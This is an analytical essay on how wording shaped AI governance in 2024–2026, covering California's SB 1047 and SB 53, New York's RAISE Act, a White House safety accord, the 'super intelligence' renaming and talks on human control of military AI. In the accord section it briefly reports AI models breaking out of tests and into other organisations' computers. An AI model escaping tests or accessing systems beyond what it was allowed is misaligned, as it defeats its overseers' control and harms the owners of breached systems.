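|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 operations, $15 million | Covered by the performance test | Not covered |
| 1.2×10^26 operations, $80 million | Covered by the compute test | Not covered, because it is too cheap |
| 1.2×10^26 operations, $120 million | Covered | Covered |

Elm has the same abilities in all three rows. The May version joined the performance test to the compute test with "or", so the performance test could only add models to those the compute test already covered. This protected the public if more efficient training let dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. The May version joined the cost test with "and", so that test could only remove models. This protected developers if cheaper computing pushed ordinary models above the threshold.

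The state agency could change the compute threshold, but doing so would not have restored the earlier safeguard. Even if it had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the $15 million version of Elm would have failed the cost test.

A cost test has a reasonable purpose, since a company that spends $100 million on a model can afford to assess its risks, while a university group might not be able to. However, training cost does not determine how much harm a model could do. The legislators could have addressed both concerns by exempting only cheap models that performed below a set level.

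### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting.

The governor's objection that the bill covered only large models applied more strongly to the final bill than to the May version, because the Assembly, trying to satisfy critics, had removed the one test that could have covered smaller models. The May version would have only partly addressed this objection, since its test measured general performance and would have missed a small model that was dangerous in a single field, such as biology.

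The size of the models was probably not the decisive objection. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and has no performance test. For most duties, it replaced the cost test with a revenue test, so in that respect it depends even more on size.

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the duties changed much more than the definition. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, to be able to shut down their models and to hire auditors. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish what they do and report serious incidents. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. A similar definition became acceptable once the duties were lighter, although narrowing it had not been enough to get SB 1047 signed.

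### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model by the 10^26-operation threshold, narrowed by a $100 million cost test and widened by a distillation rule.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's SB 53. A New York governor can sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to amend it in the next session, so the bargaining continued after both houses had voted. It ended with the March 2026 amendments, which replaced the act's definitions with those of SB 53.

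The amendments widened the law's coverage by removing the cost test, which made the version of Elm that took 1.2×10^26 operations and cost $80 million a frontier model. They also narrowed coverage by removing the distillation rule, so a model that copied the abilities of a much larger one could stay outside the law. The more expensive version of Elm was a frontier model before and after the amendments.

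Covering the additional models may have little practical effect, because a developer below the revenue threshold has only the basic duties and faces no fine for failing to report an incident. But a large company that sells a distilled model might have had full duties under the original text, so the amendments probably weakened the law where it mattered more.

Matching California lets developers use one definition in both states, and Illinois later adopted the same threshold. But New York also copied a gap that its own legislators had already tried to close, so neither state's law covers the models that the other misses.

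### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Several of the companies had already disclosed that their models had broken out of tests or into other organisations' computers.

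*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

| Layer | What a company should have | What the accord apparently leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Which results are too dangerous |
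| Internal checks | A team that tests the controls and confirms that staff fix any problems | How independent the team must be |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Who qualifies, how often they visit and what they may see |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed | Deadlines, and whether the public learns anything |

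In a legal text, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" usually makes a recommendation. In Mascellino's account, companies "should" establish the four layers, although the signatories also committed themselves to these measures without waiting for legislation. The companies have therefore promised to do things that the text mostly describes as advisable.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The phrase implies that the accord is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company would not break any law by failing to hire an auditor.

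A company that falsely claimed to have carried out the measures could face more legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company's claim to have kept a promise is harder to disprove when the promise is vague.

One of the more specific promises, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is that companies will ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clearly covers the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the test. It less clearly covers a model that breaks into a bank because a criminal told it to, since the user intended the break-in but the developer did not, and the phrase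 doesn't specify whose intention counts.

"Frontier models" is also unclear, because the accord appears to set no threshold for compute, revenue or capability. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also trains its own models. It has promised something only if those models count as frontier models, and Nvidia can apparently decide that for itself.

The signatories and their supporters interpreted the accord differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower AI development, described it as only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both readings fit the accord's suggestion that making the steps into law "may make sense" over time. Supporters of regulation can treat that as a plan, while opponents can point out that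 "may" is not a commitment.

The accord could still do some good. A board committee that receives an auditor's bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance later, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

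The White House had already obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Some called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord, three years later, mentions auditors more explicitly but still largely lets the companies choose the auditor and decide the consequences of a bad audit.

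Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A task force can pressure companies, but creating one does not make the accord enforceable.

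### When vagueness postpones a dispute

Vague wording helped produce agreement in both Brussels and Washington, but the disagreement soon returned in the EU. The Commission has to enforce the AI Act and companies need to know which risks to assess, so both needed a decision on what "systemic risk" included. No one has to define "unintended ways" in the accord yet, so Amodei and Sacks can keep their different readings until Congress writes a law or an incident forces the companies to explain what they promised.

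Postponing a dispute also changes who takes part in it. Elected members of the Parliament negotiated the Act, while independent experts drafted the code of practice after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. So a group that accepts a vague term because it expects to win the argument later needs to know who will be involved then. The Parliament secured binding duties for developers in 2023, but it had much less control over which risks those duties would cover.

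Exact wording settles more of the dispute at once, but it does not always narrow a law. New York covered more models when it removed its cost test. SB 1047 became narrower because its critics won an extra condition, a $100 million cost threshold. A vague condition such as "unusually expensive" would also have narrowed the bill, but less predictably. With the exact figure, anyone could see what the critics had gained.

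Bargaining also changes the wording of voluntary measures. A draft executive order of May 2026 asked AI companies to give the government access to certain frontier models for a 90-day review. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, according to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports. Companies could decline the review under either version, but the change left the government two fewer months to look for dangerous abilities in the models it reviewed. If both versions had asked only for "timely access", the companies could have won the same concession without any visible change to the text.

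## What does vague wording do in international negotiations?

Diplomats sometimes choose wording that each side can read in its own way, a practice they call *constructive ambiguity*. Many writers credit the term to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. In *A Dictionary of Diplomacy*, G. R. Berridge and Alan James explain that such wording disguises a question the parties cannot settle and lets each claim to have won a concession. They can then sign a text and move on to other matters. Problems arise later, when someone has to carry out the agreement and the two readings require different things.

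Vague wording in Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement had both effects. The parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists took this to mean that the IRA had to give up its weapons, while Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, took it as a promise to try. The wording helped the parties reach a deal that ended most of the violence. But disputes over disarmament contributed to several suspensions of the new government, and the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005.

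The term covers only deliberate vagueness. A text can also be vague because negotiators ran out of time, or because a word such as *anquan* has two English translations. Outsiders often cannot tell why a text is vague.

### The name of AI at the IMF

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The same day, a State Department official emailed staff at the bureau in charge of US missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies, telling them to change the term in all "documents and positions", according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). American representatives used "SI" at a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. The executive order to all federal agencies followed on 29 September.

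After President Xi Jinping of China visited Washington that week, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China's Foreign Ministry described this differently on 26 September, when its spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

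"Respects" can mean that China will adopt the term or only that it does not object to Americans using it. The second reading fits China's own usage. The spokesperson used "artificial intelligence" later in the same reply, and two months later China's state news agency was still using the ordinary Chinese term, for example in 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The reply let Washington announce an agreement without Beijing having to change anything.

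The US Treasury then took the name to the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), made up of finance ministers and central bankers who advise the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on its direction. According to the IMF, the committee takes no formal votes and generally works by consensus. One large member can therefore hold up a joint text.

The committee met in Bangkok in mid-October. Erin Browne, the Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, said that the United States was asking other members to put "super intelligence" in the committee's statement and that using the term was a clear priority. She declined to prejudge the talks when asked whether the United States would refuse to endorse a statement without it. 东方财富网's *美国力推国际社会将“AI”改称“超级智能” 谋求写入IMFC声明* (2026) also cites unnamed people who said that US officials had hinted they would insist, which surprised some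 members. One possible compromise was to write "new technologies" instead of "AI" or "super intelligence".

On 17 October the committee's chair, Saudi Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, issued a statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and did not mention artificial intelligence. In it, he credited these technologies with boosting investment and trade but warned that their uncertain impact could add to financial vulnerabilities. He said all members had agreed to the language, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026).

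The naming dispute almost certainly changed the wording. A year earlier, The Sun had listed advances in artificial intelligence among the concerns members raised at the same meeting. In 2026 the neutral phrase appeared two days after Browne's demand became public and resembled the reported compromise.

The dispute does not by itself explain why Al-Jadaan issued a chair's statement instead of a joint communiqué. The committee's members were divided over much more than AI. By April 2026 they had already failed to issue a joint statement on eight occasions, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank.

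There is no sign that the name affected economic policy. The members knew which technology they meant and disagreed only about its name, so a new phrase could settle the dispute without hiding another. The phrase also created no duties. If a treaty attached duties to it, someone would have to decide whether a spam filter, for example, is an "advanced" intelligence technology.

Reuters saw the dispute over replacing "AI" with "SI" as partly about who leads on AI governance and sets international standards, according to 金融界's *美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026). The United States, which held the 2026 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, wanted the new term to spread there too.

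### "Human control" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This time the two governments used phrases that sounded compatible, but nobody published a shared text defining them.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without giving a specific definition. Trump now uses that word for all AI, so it is unclear what they were discussing.

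The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

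Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" SI makes, and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are two different rules. The first covers everything from launching missiles to reordering fuel, while the second leaves out whatever a government considers minor. If "SI" had its research meaning, neither rule would cover ordinary weapons software.

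A US captain might switch on a ship's automatic defences, which an hour later shoot down a Chinese drone without anyone approving the shot. The captain could say that a human was involved, because a person turned the system on. China could reply that no human controlled the decision to fire. Both governments could cite the Shenzhen understanding, but neither could point to a sentence that settles the matter. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, likewise notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

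In an earlier, narrower agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They did not define "control" either, but they named one decision, which leaves less room for dispute than "any military decisions". The two countries can therefore agree on more specific wording, at least when the subject is narrow and both already want the same thing.

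The vaguer Shenzhen language may still be useful if officials fill in the details. In September the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. They could at least use it to tell each other which military systems they consider under human control.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments in Geneva have argued for much longer over human control of weapons. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets on their own. That year the British organisation Article 36 began promoting the phrase *meaningful human control*.

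The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof found in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that nearly everyone agreed weapons should be under such control, but there was no agreement on what it required. Someone who has two seconds to approve each strike on a screen has control in one sense, but some people would call it meaningful only if that person had enough time and information to refuse.

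Some governments preferred other words to "control". Since 2012 the Pentagon has asked in its policy for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the United States argued in Geneva that weapons should carry out a commander's intentions, and that more direct control does not always achieve this. A missile that steers itself may hit the intended target more reliably than one that a person guides. Supporters of "control" reply that a commander who does not know what a weapon will strike, or when, cannot judge whether the attack is lawful.

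The difference matters for real weapons. Suppose an officer sends a drone over a 20-square-kilometre area for two hours. The drone attacks any vehicle that matches its stored profile of a tank, without asking for approval, but the officer can recall it. The table shows how positions that governments and campaigners have taken during the talks would apply to this drone.

| Position | Main supporters | Is the drone acceptable? |
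|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Article 36, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and states including Austria, Brazil and Chile | No, if a person must approve each attack; possibly, if limits on area and time plus a recall button are enough |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | Yes, if the officer exercised proper judgement before launching it |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | It depends on the setting, such as whether civilians are nearby |
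| A ban on weapons with five traits, including that nobody can stop them once they start | China | Yes, because the officer can recall it |
| Each state chooses its own form of control | Russia | Yes, if the state using it considers its control sufficient |

A government can support a ban on "autonomous weapons" and give up little if it defines the term narrowly. In 2018, China described the weapons it was concerned about as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. A Chinese official and an Austrian one could therefore both call for a ban while disagreeing about almost every weapon a company might actually build.

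Negotiators tried to get around the dispute by changing the wording. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles that used the neutral term "human-machine interaction". A 2025 draft from the chair of the talks combined the competing terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither wording worked as well as the IMF's new phrase, because the governments disagreed about which weapons to allow as well as what to call the safeguard.

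On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

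"Rules" is therefore ambiguous in a second way. States that want a treaty can treat the decision as the start of treaty negotiations, while the United States can support it without accepting a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a decision that promised a treaty would probably have failed, which is fairly good evidence that vagueness helped. But campaigners did not get what they wanted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and he was still calling for action on such weapons two days after the Geneva decision, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

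### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, a day before Trump's speech at the UN, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

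The signatories ask companies to test and independently evaluate their models before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call does not identify any thresholds, or anyone to decide when a model has crossed one. Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold that they have not defined together and may not know a model has crossed. There are at least three ways to fill the gap, each with a different result:

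- **Company thresholds.** OpenAI placed its model Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September. Had the institution existed and used OpenAI's threshold, states would have met that month. But a company that reworded a threshold, as Anthropic did in May, could also change when states had to meet.
- **Common capability thresholds.** States would have to agree on the ability, the test and the tester. The opposite verdicts of two Chinese research groups on self-replication show how hard that could be.
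- **A compute threshold.** This would be easier to check, but it would miss efficiently trained models.

Germany wants the EU AI Act's compute threshold raised, and the European Commission has not raised it. Despite this disagreement, both signatories can support "capability thresholds" in an international text because the phrase does not commit either of them to a level.

Some of the Call's other wording is ambiguous. It lists "mandatory" testing among the things companies should do. A company could satisfy that by requiring its own staff to run tests, whereas a legislator might read it as support for a law. The Call also doesn't define "frontier AI models", so an institution would have to decide whether to define them relative to other models, by a fixed level or by how dangerous they are before it knew which models to examine.

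In the Call's defence, it is an appeal to begin negotiations, and leaders cannot agree on technical tests in a one-page statement. Bello reports that support grew to 29 countries and the European Commission by late October. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and leading AI companies also promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings when serious incidents occur.

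The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded the Call, according to the trade news service Telecompaper. The minister had an interest in saying so, though Mottley's account lends the claim some support.

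Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year. He also wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and unified terminology, according to 谭's report from the summit. Comparable evaluations and shared terms would address part of Bello's objection, since states could agree on what a test result means before agreeing on which result should bring them together.

Clearer thresholds would probably not have persuaded the US government. Trump told the UN that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Two months later he apparently agreed with Xi on human control of military AI. These positions are consistent, because people can control a machine without letting an international body control its owner. The Call's title uses "control" to mean human control of machines, but the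 institution it proposes comes closer to international control of their owners.

### Did the wording change the outcome?

The cases involve different kinds of disagreement, which affected how well new or vague words worked.

| Case | Shared wording | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| China's reply, September | China "respects" the US term | Whether China would use it |
| IMF committee, October | "Advanced intelligence technologies" | The name of the technology |
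| Shenzhen, November | None published; both sides stressed human involvement or control | Which military decisions need a human, and what the human must do |
| Geneva, November | "Rules" on autonomous weapons | Whether they will bind states, and which weapons they will restrict |
| Call for Control, September | "Capability thresholds" | Which abilities count, and who decides |

The evidence that wording made the difference is stronger when a precise proposal failed and a vaguer one succeeded. The IMF episode comes closest to this pattern. The committee did not adopt the term the United States wanted, but all members accepted the substitute. However, nobody outside the talks knows whether the United States would have blocked a statement that said "artificial intelligence".

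The evidence from Geneva is weaker but still useful, because the consensus rule and the public positions of Russia and the United States make it unlikely that a commitment to a treaty would have passed. No rejected drafts are public for Shenzhen or the Call. The leaders in Shenzhen may have chosen broad language to hide a disagreement, or may never have discussed the details. Governments may have signed the Call because its thresholds were vague, but many of them might also have accepted a short list of dangerous abilities.

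China's reply is the clearest example of wording that let both sides claim success, yet it is hard to find any outcome that depended on that wording. The two governments also agreed on a safety channel at the same summit, but there is no evidence that China's courtesy about the name helped secure it.

Disagreements about substance are harder to avoid. The experts in Geneva are due to produce a text on autonomous weapons by late 2028. If it specifies when a human must be able to stop an attack, a government that accepted the word "rules" in 2026 will have to decide whether it can accept that particular rule.
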